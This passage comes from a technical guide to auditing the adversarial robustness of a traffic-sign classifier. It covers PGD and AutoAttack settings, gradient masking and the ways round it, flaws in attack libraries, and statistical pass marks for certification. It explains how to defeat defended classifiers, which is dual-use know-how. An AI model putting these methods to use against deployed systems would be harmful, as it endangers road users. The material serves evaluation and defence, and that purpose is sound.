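Each step lowers the score by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.175. Changes within a budget of ε can lower it by at most 3.5ε, so the decision flips at ε = 0.3/3.5, or about 0.086. With a budget of 0.08, the score can't fall below 0.02, so no permitted change can flip the decision. We can prove this because the classifier is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, so a failed attack doesn't prove that every other permitted change would fail too.

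Even this classifier can pass a test that uses too few steps. Suppose the random start is (0.68, 0.15, 0.42), where the score is 0.52. The next three steps lower the score to 0.345, 0.17 and 0.01, and the fourth makes it negative. A tester who stopped after three steps would wrongly count the image as robust.

### Why a pass is weaker than a fail

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every change within the budget. When an attack succeeds, it produces an altered image, and anyone can confirm the result by measuring the change and running the classifier again. When it fails, a harmful change may still exist. The accuracy that an attack leaves is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. (A lower bound requires a proof.)

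A fail on this test is more conclusive than a pass. A better attack could only have lowered the traffic-sign classifier's score of 21%, so the fail stands even if the attack was crude, provided the budget was reasonable. If the classifier had scored 93% and passed, the verdict would have depended on how thoroughly the testers had searched for successful attacks.

Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3 and attacked it with increasing effort. Their figures show how much that effort can matter.

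| Steps | Random starts | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the fast gradient sign method, FGSM) | – | 95.6% |
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

With a pass mark of 90%, the classifier passes the first four of these tests and fails the last. A report that listed only "PGD, ε = 0.3" could describe any of the last four tests.

### Settings that flatter the classifier

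Too few steps, or steps that are too small, can keep the attack from using its full budget. N steps of size α move a value by at most Nα. A random start may lie at one edge of the budget while the harmful change lies at the other, a distance of 2ε, so Nα should be at least 2ε, and ideally several times that, because the gradient can change direction on the way. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used 20 steps of ε/4, for a total reach of 5ε.

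*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) shows what happens below that limit. It reports attacks on a small neural network that detects network intrusions, with accuracy averaged over budgets up to 0.3. Ten PGD steps of 0.01 left an average accuracy of 0.761, while one full-size FGSM step left 0.713, even though the iterated attack should have been stronger. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to the projection and to the way the data was scaled, but the step size explains most of it. Ten steps of 0.01 cover at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget. The average fell to 0.724 with steps of 0.02, and to 0.679, below the FGSM result, with steps of 0.05, which are enough to cross the whole budget.

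Steps can also be too large. If the step size α is 2ε, each step moves every value with a nonzero gradient to one edge of its range, so the attack never tries anything in between.

The number of starts matters because a run can get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. Suppose a random start has a 10% chance of leading to a wrong answer on a certain image. One start will miss it 90% of the time, but 20 starts will all miss it only 12% of the time. The tester has to keep the worst result for each image, because averaging the accuracy over the 20 runs would lose this benefit. Keeping the worst result also matters within a run, since the last image the attack produces isn't always the most harmful.

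The least obvious setting is the loss function, which is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If the three highest scores are 3, 1 and 0, with the correct class first, its probability is about 84% and the gradient is useful. Multiplying all the model's scores by 100 doesn't change the classifier's answers, but it makes the other classes' probabilities so small that the computer rounds them to zero. The gradient then becomes zero too, so the loss is saturated and PGD has no direction to follow.

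*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) replaces cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR). The DLR subtracts the highest wrong-class score from the correct class's score, divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and negates the result. In the example, the DLR is −2/3, and multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't change it.

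The loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 models, the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.8%. Adjusting the step size automatically reduced this to 54.0%, and changing the loss as well reduced it to 48.5%.

### Gradient masking

Some classifiers defeat PGD because their design causes gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. For example, a sign assistant might round every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before the network receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack makes no progress. The tester would record nearly perfect robustness, but an attacker could instead compute the network's gradient with respect to the rounded image and use that.

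Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three causes and a way round each:

- Operations such as rounding have no useful gradient. The tester runs the classifier normally but treats the operation as if it did nothing when computing the gradient.
- Random changes to the image or the network make each gradient unreliable. The tester averages the gradient over many random draws.
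- Very long chains of computation make the gradient shrink to nothing or explode. The tester rewrites the problem in other variables so that the gradient avoids the chain.

They also list signs that something is wrong. A single-step attack may fool the classifier more often than an iterated one, or a black-box attack may do better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows more. Trying about 100,000 random changes may reveal adversarial examples that PGD missed. Accuracy may also stay flat as the budget grows, or remain above zero at a huge ε.

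These signs show that the test isn't working, but masking may not be the reason. In the intrusion detector, the single-step attack was stronger because the iterated attack's steps were too short. Croce and Hein attacked nine digit classifiers, and on eight of them a black-box attack reduced accuracy more than any of the gradient attacks did. A small gap of this kind can also be harmless. On the classifier of Mądry and colleagues it was only 2 points, which is a reason to report the lower figure but not to suspect that the defence only appears to work.

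The absence of these signs also doesn't prove that a classifier is free of gradient obfuscation. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers had started to treat the list as a sufficient test, even though it doesn't cover every case, especially for defences that add random noise. Athalye and colleagues had already said that their list was incomplete.

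### Published figures that later fell

Gradient masking used to be very common in published defences. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Attacks designed to get round the masking cut the accuracy of six of them to between 0% and 9%, and partly broke the seventh. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy.

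Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recent defences, chosen to illustrate different ideas. Nearly all had already been tested with adaptive attacks, but better adaptive attacks broke all thirteen. In most cases the defended classifier ended up no more accurate than a baseline model. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. Many of the original testers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence, or had maximised a loss that could be high even when the classifier was right.

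One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, makes the gradient useless on purpose. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are largest, so the scores change abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to nearby points.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 later analysis had shown more than thirty published, peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Most of the researchers who developed them published their code, and they had no obvious wish to deceive. But they wanted their defences to work, as a developer does before an audit, and when an attack fails, the result looks the same whether the attack was weak or the defence works.

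### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein blamed many of these errors on the need to tune the attack by hand for each defence. Their AutoAttack package, which BSI ran on its X-ray classifier, fixes the settings of its four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps. The step size starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints the program halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and then continues from the best image so far.
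- Auto-PGD with a version of the DLR loss that aims at a chosen wrong class. It makes one run for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. It gets 5,000 queries per image and uses no gradients.

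An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Tests on three models for small colour photographs, at budgets of about 8/255, show why the combination works better than any single attack.

| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained by Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
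| Model with a saturated loss | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

The gradient attacks agree closely on the first model. On the second, an auditor who used only cross-entropy would at best have reported almost twice the true figure. On the third, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the gradient-free attack did best.

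AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the published figure for 48 of 49 models, by more than 10 points for 13 of them. The largest drop was from 64% to zero, for a digit classifier. In the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the model's developers had used 180 restarts. The plain adversarially trained models usually lost only a few points, so PGD had measured them fairly well. The big losses came mostly from unusual designs, so auditors should be most suspicious of those.

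*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is still the standard tool of the public leaderboard RobustBench. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, varied attacks and automatic convergence checks. The varied attacks and convergence checks match two items on an earlier checklist for testers. That checklist also included adaptive attacks, which a fixed package can't supply.

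A shortened version of the test may be good enough for a first look. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes one with 40 steps instead of 100, without the FAB attack and on a quarter of the images. Its accuracies were about 0.5 percentage points too high. That error is tolerable during development, but an auditor shouldn't accept the shortened test for a classifier that scores 90.3% against a pass mark of 90%.

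### When the tester has to adapt the attack

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. There is good evidence that stronger attacks exist. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, cites one that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It handles losses in which the gradient of one term dominates the gradient of the other.

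The audited sign classifier is an ordinary ResNet-18 without any defence, so the standard package should be enough for it. The tester should plan an adapted attack if the system contains any of the following:

- a step that rounds, compresses or cleans the image inside the part under attack
- deliberate randomness
- several networks that vote
- a detector that rejects suspicious images, since the attack then has to fool the detector as well
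- any component that the developer added in order to resist attacks.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues advise starting with plain gradient ascent on the complete system and adding complexity only if this fails. They found that complicated defences often depend on one or two parts, and that an attack on those parts is simpler and stronger.

They also insist that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, which was true in 2020 but may not stay true. Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the paper and code for each defence and asked them to break it. In early 2025, the agents succeeded on 13% to 21% of 51 real implementations, and on up to 75% of versions that researchers had rewritten as exercises. AI agents have become far better at programming since then, so these scores are out of date. An auditor can now run such an agent against the classifier as a cheap extra check, and any success is easy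 to verify.

Of 211 papers with public code, the same project's team got only 46 to run. Most of the failures were due to outdated libraries and missing instructions. An audit requirement should therefore oblige the developer to hand over a version that runs, along with its software environment.

### The attack software can be wrong too

Two implementations of the same attack can give different results. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and scored each by how close it came, across all budgets, to the best result from any attack on each image. A score of 100% is a perfect match.

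Under the L∞ norm on small colour photographs, the original Auto-PGD scored 97.5%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library from IBM, scored 77.5%. On larger photographs, the original code, which used cross-entropy loss by default, scored only 39.1%, while another library's version, which used the DLR loss, scored 97%. The study also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash.

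Part of the gap between libraries comes from the benchmark's rules. Each attack was limited to 2,000 passes through the model per image, and the IBM version used many of them on its default of five restarts, while the original used one restart. The gap would probably be smaller without that limit, but testers do have limits, and few would think to check a default like that. Auditors should explain the default settings they keep as well as the ones they change.

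*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that mentions the AI Act, warns that a weak attack could lead to the certification of a model that is easy to fool. A simple precaution is to run the attack first on a public model whose result is known. If the attack program leaves the adversarially trained model in the table above at 52% accuracy instead of 44%, the auditor should fix the program before testing anything else.

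### Classifiers without a gradient

Many security products use decision trees instead of neural networks. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, such as whether a web address is longer than 60 characters, and gives the same score to every input with the same answers. The score's gradient is therefore zero except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist, so PGD can't run.

Rajhans and Khawarev instead tried three black-box attacks on tree models. One, ZOO, changes each feature slightly and estimates a gradient from the effect on the loss. It had almost no effect on XGBoost, a popular method that adds up many small trees. On a dataset of phishing websites, the model's accuracy was 0.981 without an attack. Averaged over all budgets, it was 0.980 under ZOO and 0.362 under Square Attack. The difference was similar across four datasets and five random seeds.

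An auditor who had used only ZOO would have called a very fragile model almost perfectly robust. But no attack was best by a wide margin on every dataset. A third method, HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's final answer, came close to Square Attack on some datasets and was far weaker on others. The three attacks had different numbers of queries, so their exact order is uncertain. All three could also produce records that no real traffic would contain, so the absolute scores may exaggerate the danger. That doesn't explain ZOO's failure, because it had the same freedom as the other two.

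### Weak spots behind the average

Even a perfect attack gives only an average result over the test images. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) try to expose the weakest cases. They pick training images close to the boundary between two classes, mislabel them and train the model with its usual defence. Then they check whether a change within the budget restores the correct label. With one adversarially trained model, it did so for 91.1% of the planted images whose wrong label the model had learned. An ordinary attack at the same budget succeeded on 36.8% of normal images.

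The gap is large, but what it means for a product is unclear. The method creates images that fit poorly among correctly labelled neighbours, which may make the model quick to return to the right answer. It also requires control over the training, and the auditor tests a different model from the one on sale. For a finished sign classifier, the results for each class and each image show weak spots more directly.

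### What the requirement fixes and the report states

| Item | The requirement fixes | The report states |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | ε, its norm and scale, and where in the pipeline the change happens | The largest change in the saved images |
| Attacks | AutoAttack or an equivalent set, with at least one attack that uses no gradients | Accuracy after each attack and after all of them together |
| Loss | At least one that does not saturate | The share of images whose gradient is zero |
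| Steps | A minimum number, and a total reach of at least 2ε | Step size, final number of steps and accuracy at each stage |
| Starts | A minimum number of random starts, with the worst result for each image | Number of starts and random seeds |
| Special components | Who designs an adapted attack, and when | How the gradient gets past each component |
| Scoring | Accuracy over all test images | Ordinary accuracy on the same images |
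| Software | Name and version | Settings, and the result on a public model |

The scoring rule prevents the common mistake of subtracting an attack's success rate from 100% to get accuracy under attack. Many papers report a success rate that counts only images the classifier got right before the attack. If ordinary accuracy is 95% and the attack succeeds on 10% of those images, accuracy under attack is 85.5%, not 90%.

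The tester should also hand over the altered images. A second auditor can then confirm every error in minutes without repeating the attack.

No fixed number of steps suits every model, so the requirement also needs a stopping rule. It could work like this:

1. Run PGD with 20 steps of ε/4 from five random starts. If accuracy is below the pass mark, stop, because the classifier has failed.
2. Otherwise, double the steps and the starts. Repeat until a doubling lowers accuracy by less than 0.2 points, which is about five images in a test set of 2,580.
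3. Run the other attacks, including the one without gradients. If they break more than a handful of images that PGD missed, look for masking or a faulty setting, correct the attack and return to step 2.
4. Give the verdict on the images that survived every attack.

A tester would have had to continue step 2 for the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, because raising the number of attack steps from 40 to 100, with 20 starts in both cases, still lowered its accuracy by 1.1 percentage points.

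Step 3 is necessary because a score can stop falling even when the model is fragile. Rajhans and Khawarev gave ZOO ten times as many steps against the phishing detector, and the detector's score stayed at 0.92. The test had converged by the standard in step 2 alone, but Square Attack had already shown that the model was fragile. Plots of the loss aren't enough to show whether a model is robust either. Durgule found that the loss rose in much the same way on adversarially trained models with very different robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein saw fixed-step attacks level off below the loss that Auto-PGD reached.

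The requirement should set the tolerance and the list of attacks before the test begins, because a developer who runs the test gains from stopping early. Nobody can tell from a figure of 91% that one more doubling would have lowered it to 89%.

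## Setting the pass mark and the number of test images

Alagarswamy and colleagues used the same pass mark, 90%, for heavy rain and for a PGD attack. Whether any classifier can reach 90% against the attack depends on the attack's budget, so whoever sets the pass mark should first check what existing classifiers achieve at that budget.

### What robust classifiers achieve

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed all 186 adversarially trained models on the public leaderboard RobustBench in July 2026. The table shows the most robust model for each benchmark.

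| Benchmark | Budget | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | L2, 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | L∞, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | L∞, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | L∞, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% |

A pass mark of 90% would fail every model on the leaderboard. The newest entry is from 2024, so unlisted defences may do better, but Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 curves level off near 90%.

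Traffic signs are easier, because their makers design them to look different from one another. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) reports results for images of 16 classes of US signs, resized to 32 by 32 pixels. Each row of the table is a network trained on images attacked at a different L∞ budget. The last three columns give its accuracy under 20-step PGD attacks, with budgets in grey levels out of 255.

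| Budget in training | No attack | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 61.6% | 24.7% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 91.9% | 56.5% | 12.0% |
| 8 | 98.7% | 93.6% | 76.2% | 28.1% |
| 16 | 97.0% | 92.5% | 86.8% | 54.0% |
| 32 | 65.6% | 50.8% | 46.1% | 36.5% |

Based on these figures, a 90% pass mark is realistic at 4 levels, slightly too high at 8 and unachievable at 16. Training methods have improved since 2019, which should raise the scores. But AutoAttack is stricter than 20 steps of PGD, and a classifier with 43 classes has more ways to be wrong, both of which should lower them.

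The first row also helps interpret the 21% from the 2023 audit. An undefended network scored 25% at 8 levels and 5% at 16. *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) reports that another undefended network fell from 84.9% to 4.2% at a budget of 0.3 on normalised images. It scored the same at 0.2, because ten steps of 0.02 can't change a value by more than 0.2. These are different networks and different signs, but a score of 21% would fit a budget slightly above 8 levels far better than one of 76. The verdict was also predictable, because undefended networks nearly always fail a white-box attack at these budgets. The pass mark therefore only matters for comparing defended networks.

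Pass marks for pixel attacks don't carry over to other disturbances. In the 2019 experiments, the network trained at 16 levels classified 42.5% of stop signs correctly after an attacker added stickers, while a network trained on images with small adversarial rectangles classified 90.5% correctly. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* compares ten training and filtering methods on four networks, using GTSRB signs with simulated shadows, light and stickers. No combination of method and network exceeded 80% accuracy on any of the three disturbances, even though the attacker had designed them against a different network. The comparison leaves out adversarial training, so it doesn't show that 80% is the limit.

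The pass mark also has to refer to the same quantity that the test measures. *PRBench* (2025) lists a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 46.3% under AutoAttack and a "probabilistic robustness" of 99.6% for random changes of up to 0.03. The second figure is higher than the network's ordinary accuracy of 83.8%, so it can't be a share of all test images. This network would easily meet a requirement for "90% robustness" on the second measure but fall far short of it on the first.

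### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Bunzel compared the defended models on RobustBench with undefended ones of the same design to measure how much robust training reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Where he had figures for exactly the same design, the average loss at the L∞ budgets above was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. Papers on defences rarely report this loss because they compare new robust models with older robust ones.

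Accuracy fell much less on the signs in the 2019 experiments. Training at 8 levels did not reduce it and training at 16 lowered it by 1.7 points, although training at 32 made the network unusable. The 1.7-point drop more than doubled the share of misread signs, from 1.3% to 3.0%. A driver would encounter those extra errors every week on ordinary roads, even if an attack never happened.

A robustness requirement therefore needs a second pass mark, for accuracy on the same images before the attack. Without it, a developer could meet the robustness mark by sacrificing accuracy on unattacked images, and the audit would record only the gain in robustness.

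### Three sources for the number

Tolerable harm is the best basis for the pass mark where someone can estimate how often the disturbance occurs. Suppose a car passes 10,000 signs a year, 500 of them in heavy rain. At 90% accuracy, the assistant misreads 50 of those 500. If the driver overlooks one error in 50, each car produces one unnoticed error a year, and a million cars produce a million such errors. A maker who will accept only one unnoticed error per car every ten years needs 99% accuracy. Readers can dispute each of these inputs separately, which they can't do with a bare statement that 90% is reliable enough.

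Some errors also do more harm than others. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) reports both accuracy and a safety score that grades errors by safety level. Under a PGD attack on GTSRB signs, one network's accuracy fell by 47.4% and its safety score by 47.0%, so the safety score added little in that case. The score would matter for a classifier whose errors were concentrated on stop signs.

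This method doesn't work for pixel attacks, because nobody knows how often they happen and the attacker chooses the images. A robust accuracy of 70% doesn't mean that the classifier will misread 30% of signs on the road. The alternative is to set the floor from current practice, here the sign results above. This has the same weakness as any floor based on a benchmark.

A reference system avoids part of that problem. The requirement names another classifier, or a group of people who see each image for a second, and the product has to do better on the same images. Using the same images makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 2,580 images, both systems get 2,240 right and 240 wrong, the product alone gets 60 right, and the reference alone gets 40 right. The overall scores are 89.1% and 88.4%, a gap that could easily arise by chance if each system were tested on a separate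 sample. But only the 100 images on which the systems differ show which is better. If the two were equally good, the product would be right on 60 or more of those images only 2.8% of the time.

### What a sample can establish

A pass mark should apply to all the images the classifier could meet, and the test set is only a sample of them. For a score p on n independent images, the usual 95% interval is

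p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the simulated rain test in the 2023 audit, with 79% on 2,580 images, this gives 77.4% to 80.6%, well below the mark.

The 2023 audit would have passed any score above 90%, so a classifier whose true accuracy was exactly 90% would have passed about half the time. A one-sided test prevents this. The auditor assumes that the true accuracy is 90% or less and calculates the probability that a classifier at exactly 90% would score at least as high as the audited classifier did. The classifier passes only if that probability is 5% or less. The test is one-sided because the auditor has no reason to reject a classifier that is more accurate than required.

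| Images | Correct answers needed to show more than 90% | Observed score | Chance of passing at a true accuracy of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 59 | 98.3% | 19% |
| 200 | 188 | 94.0% | 80% |
| 2,580 | 2,348 | 91.0% | Almost 100% |

The test can pass a classifier that is too inaccurate, which endangers drivers and other road users, or fail one that is good enough, which hurts the developer and customers who have to wait for a useful product. The 5% limit caps only the risk of the first error. The risk of the second depends on the number of images. With 2,580 images, a classifier with a true accuracy of 91% passes only about half the time, and one with 92% passes 97% of the time. Developers therefore have a good reason to pay for a larger sample, which helps them only if the classifier really is better than the mark.

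Stricter pass marks require many test images, even if the classifier makes no errors. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the tester needs 299 images without a failure, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. If the plan allows one failure, the number rises to 473. A classifier that fails on one image in 200 would pass the 299-image test only 22% of the time, so its developer should choose a larger test that allows some failures.

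The sticker results above come from 40 stop signs. A network would have to classify all 40 correctly to show that its true accuracy is above 90%, because the sample is so small.

### Independent images

All of these calculations assume that the images in the test set are drawn independently of one another. Req. 30 covers only independence between the datasets, so a developer can meet it and still violate this assumption.

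If frames from one recording end up in both the training and test data, the test score is too high, and a larger sample of the same kind won't correct it. Schweighofer and colleagues list this data leakage among the common pitfalls they have seen in real audits.

If the related frames are all in the test set, the score may be right on average but much less certain than it looks. Suppose the 2,580 images were 30 frames each of 86 physical signs. A sign half hidden by a branch would probably produce 30 errors, which are really one error counted 30 times. With m frames per sign and a correlation ρ between the results for two frames of the same sign, the sample is worth only

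n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images. If ρ is 0.5, the 2,580 frames are worth about 166 images. The interval around 79% then widens to about 73% to 85%, and a classifier would need roughly 94% instead of 91% to show that it beats a 90% mark. The simplest remedy is to use one frame per physical sign. Extra random starts or extra rain patterns don't add images either, although they make the test of each image more thorough.

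To check Req. 30, an auditor should therefore ask for the place, time and recording number of every image, and confirm that the developer divided the data by recording.

Reusing a test set causes a similar problem more slowly. A developer might try ten versions of a classifier on the same 2,580 images and submit the best. If all ten have a true accuracy of 90% and make unrelated errors, the chance that at least one passes the 5% test is nearly 40%. Real versions make similar errors, so the chance is smaller, but still well above 5%. The 2019 sign results are slightly optimistic for the same reason, because the best figure in each column comes from comparing several networks on the same images. RobustBench accepts other attacks partly because of a related risk, that new defences become over-adapted to AutoAttack.

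The auditor should keep the test images and use them for one verdict. If fresh images are too expensive, the requirement can divide the 5% among a fixed number of uses. With five uses at 1% each, the classifier must score about 91.4% on 2,580 images.

### A hypothesis test for attacks

*PROSAC*, short for "Provably Safe Certification" (Liu, Zhi and colleagues, 2024), applies the same kind of test to an attack whose settings the attacker can choose. It defines adversarial risk as the probability that the model labels an image correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The maximum adversarial risk, R*, is the risk under the attacker's best settings, with the budget and norm fixed. A model is (α, ζ)-safe if the procedure has at most a probability ζ of declaring R* below α when it is above α.

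The procedure starts from the hypothesis that R* is greater than α. For each attack setting λ, the tester measures the risk R̂(λ) on n independent images and computes a p-value, which limits how likely so low a measured risk would be if the hypothesis were true:

p(λ) = min{ exp(−n · h(min(R̂(λ), α), α)), e · P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈n · R̂(λ)⌉) }

where h(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)), e is about 2.718 and Bin(n, α) is the number of failures among n images at a failure rate of α. The tester takes the largest p-value over all settings and declares the model safe if it is at most ζ. A single setting that the model can't withstand is therefore enough to fail it.

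Liu and colleagues used α = 0.10 and ζ = 0.05 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The formula allows the attack to break about 80 of them. For 2,580 images, the formula's limit would be about 225 errors, while the exact binomial test in the previous table allows 232. The formula's limit is lower because it includes the factor e, which it needs for losses that take values between 0 and 1. The exact test is valid without this factor when answers are either right or wrong.

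Trying every setting is slow, so a search program uses the results of earlier trials to look for the most damaging settings. The search may miss the worst setting, so the guarantee needs a threshold somewhat below ζ. In one experiment, the attacker could adjust two settings of a black-box attack on a ResNet-50. The p-value was 0.029 at an L2 budget of 0.16 and 0.134 at 0.17, so under the 0.05 limit the network passed at 0.16 and failed at 0.17.

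Adversarial risk leaves out images that the model gets wrong before the attack, so a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 85% and an adversarial risk of 9% can pass with α = 0.10 even though its accuracy under attack is only 76%. The guarantee holds only for the attack used in the test. The same networks passed at larger budgets against Square Attack than against AutoAttack, so a developer who may choose the attack can choose a weak one. Liu and colleagues consider the method suitable for satisfying the AI Act's requirements. It covers the statistics, but someone still has to justify the choice of α and the attack.

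### What an average hides

A classifier can pass with high confidence and still have some inputs that are much easier to attack than the rest. Jung and Szyller mislabelled 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. An attack at 8/255 restored the true label on 91.10% of the mislabelled images whose wrong label the network had learned, compared with a success rate of 36.82% on ordinary images. At half that budget, it restored 61%. Robust accuracy on the normal test set was 51.3%, about the same as without mislabelled images, so the usual test did not reveal the weakness.

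The network had learned only 67.40% of the wrong labels, so the attack, with a recovery rate of 91.10%, restored the true label on about 61% of all planted images. The figure was about 63% for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, so the two defences are nearly equal by this measure. TRADES had a much lower recovery rate, 64.29%, but that network had learned 98% of the wrong labels.

The experiment shows that, for ordinary inputs, the average can be unremarkable even when the answers for a group of images flip very easily. It doesn't show how many correctly labelled images behave like that, since restoring a true label is probably easier than forcing an error. Jung and Szyller say that the audit supports no conclusion about an average sample. It would be a mistake to report 91% as a product's attack success rate, or to set a pass mark for it.

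If the most fragile 5% of a product's test images are mostly stop signs or mostly signs at dusk, those images need their own pass mark.

### Marks for classes and groups

Setting a separate pass mark for each class requires many test images. With 60 images per class, a classifier must get 59 right in each of the 43 classes to show more than 90% accuracy in every class. A classifier with a true accuracy of 99% in every class would do this less than 1% of the time. With 200 images per class, or 8,600 in total, it must get 188 right in each class, and a classifier with a true accuracy of 98% in every class would pass about 99% of the time. The GTSRB test set has 12,630 images, according to *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), but some classes are much rarer than others, so the auditor would need new photographs.

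A lower mark for single classes would require fewer images. With 60 images of a class, 54 correct answers are enough to show an accuracy above 80%. A requirement could combine 90% overall with 80% in each class, and keep the strictest mark for the few signs where an error is most dangerous. If the classifier has to pass in every class, the 5% limit needs no adjustment for the number of classes, because one bad class is enough to fail it.

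When the inputs describe people, the groups may be sexes or age bands. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, compared results for men and women on Adult Income, a table of personal records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. A small neural network predicted earnings above $50,000 more often for men than for women, by 18.6 percentage points without an attack and 24.2 under PGD. With adversarial training, the gap under attack was 18.9 points, so the training prevented most of the increase but did not remove the original gap.

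They then added a fairness budget, a limit on the squared difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities. At one setting it cut the gap under attack to 9.6 points and lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for high and low earners, from 74.2% to 71.1%. But among people who earned more than $50,000, the network went from recognising men more often, by 9.9 points, to recognising women more often, by 9.8 points. An auditor who checked only the first gap would have recorded an improvement and missed this reversal. The study covers one dataset and three repetitions, but Rivas and Frank also prove that closing the first gap does not determine which group the second favours.

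For road signs, the useful groups are images that share a condition, such as dusk, worn paint or a particular camera. A requirement should set a minimum accuracy for each group rather than limit the gap between groups, because a developer can close a gap by making the better group worse. The report should list the accuracy and the number of images for every group.

### The completed requirement

The values below are illustrations for the digital attack on the traffic-sign assistant. The budget of 8/255 is within the range that camera noise and the contrast of signs at dusk could justify. The marks of 98% and 70% are slightly below the 98.7% and 76.2% that the 2019 network trained at 8 levels achieved. The network trained at 16 levels was more robust but made more than twice as many everyday errors, a bad trade-off for a function that drivers use daily and attackers may never target. Those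 results come from 16 classes of US signs, so the author should first train and attack a reference network on German signs. The mark of 50% for single classes only ensures that performance does not collapse in any one class.

> Release 4.1 of the traffic-sign classifier, including its normalisation code, correctly labels more than 98% of unaltered images, more than 70% of all images under attack, and more than 50% of images under attack in each of its 43 classes. The auditor draws 200 physical signs per class at random from recordings made on German public roads in dry daylight, takes one image of each sign and resizes it to 32 × 32 pixels. None of these signs or recordings appears in the training data or in an earlier test. Before normalisation, the attack may change each of the 3,072 colour values by at most 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, and all values must stay within that scale. The tester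 runs the original AutoAttack code at its standard settings, in the version current on the day the auditor signs the test plan. The tester also runs PGD with cross-entropy loss and steps of 2/255, starting with 20 steps and five random starts, and doubles both numbers until a doubling lowers accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. An image counts as correct under attack only if the classifier labels it correctly before the attack and after every run. Before the test, the tester reproduces the published AutoAttack result of a public model to within 0.5 percentage points. Afterwards, the tester gives the auditor all altered images. The classifier passes if it correctly labels at least 8,450 of the 8,600 unaltered images, at least 6,091 of the 8,600 images under attack, and at least 113 of the 200 images under attack in every class. Each of these minimums is the threshold of a one-sided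 binomial test at the 5% level. The vehicle maker's head of functional safety justifies every value in writing before the test.

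## Proving robustness instead of attacking the model

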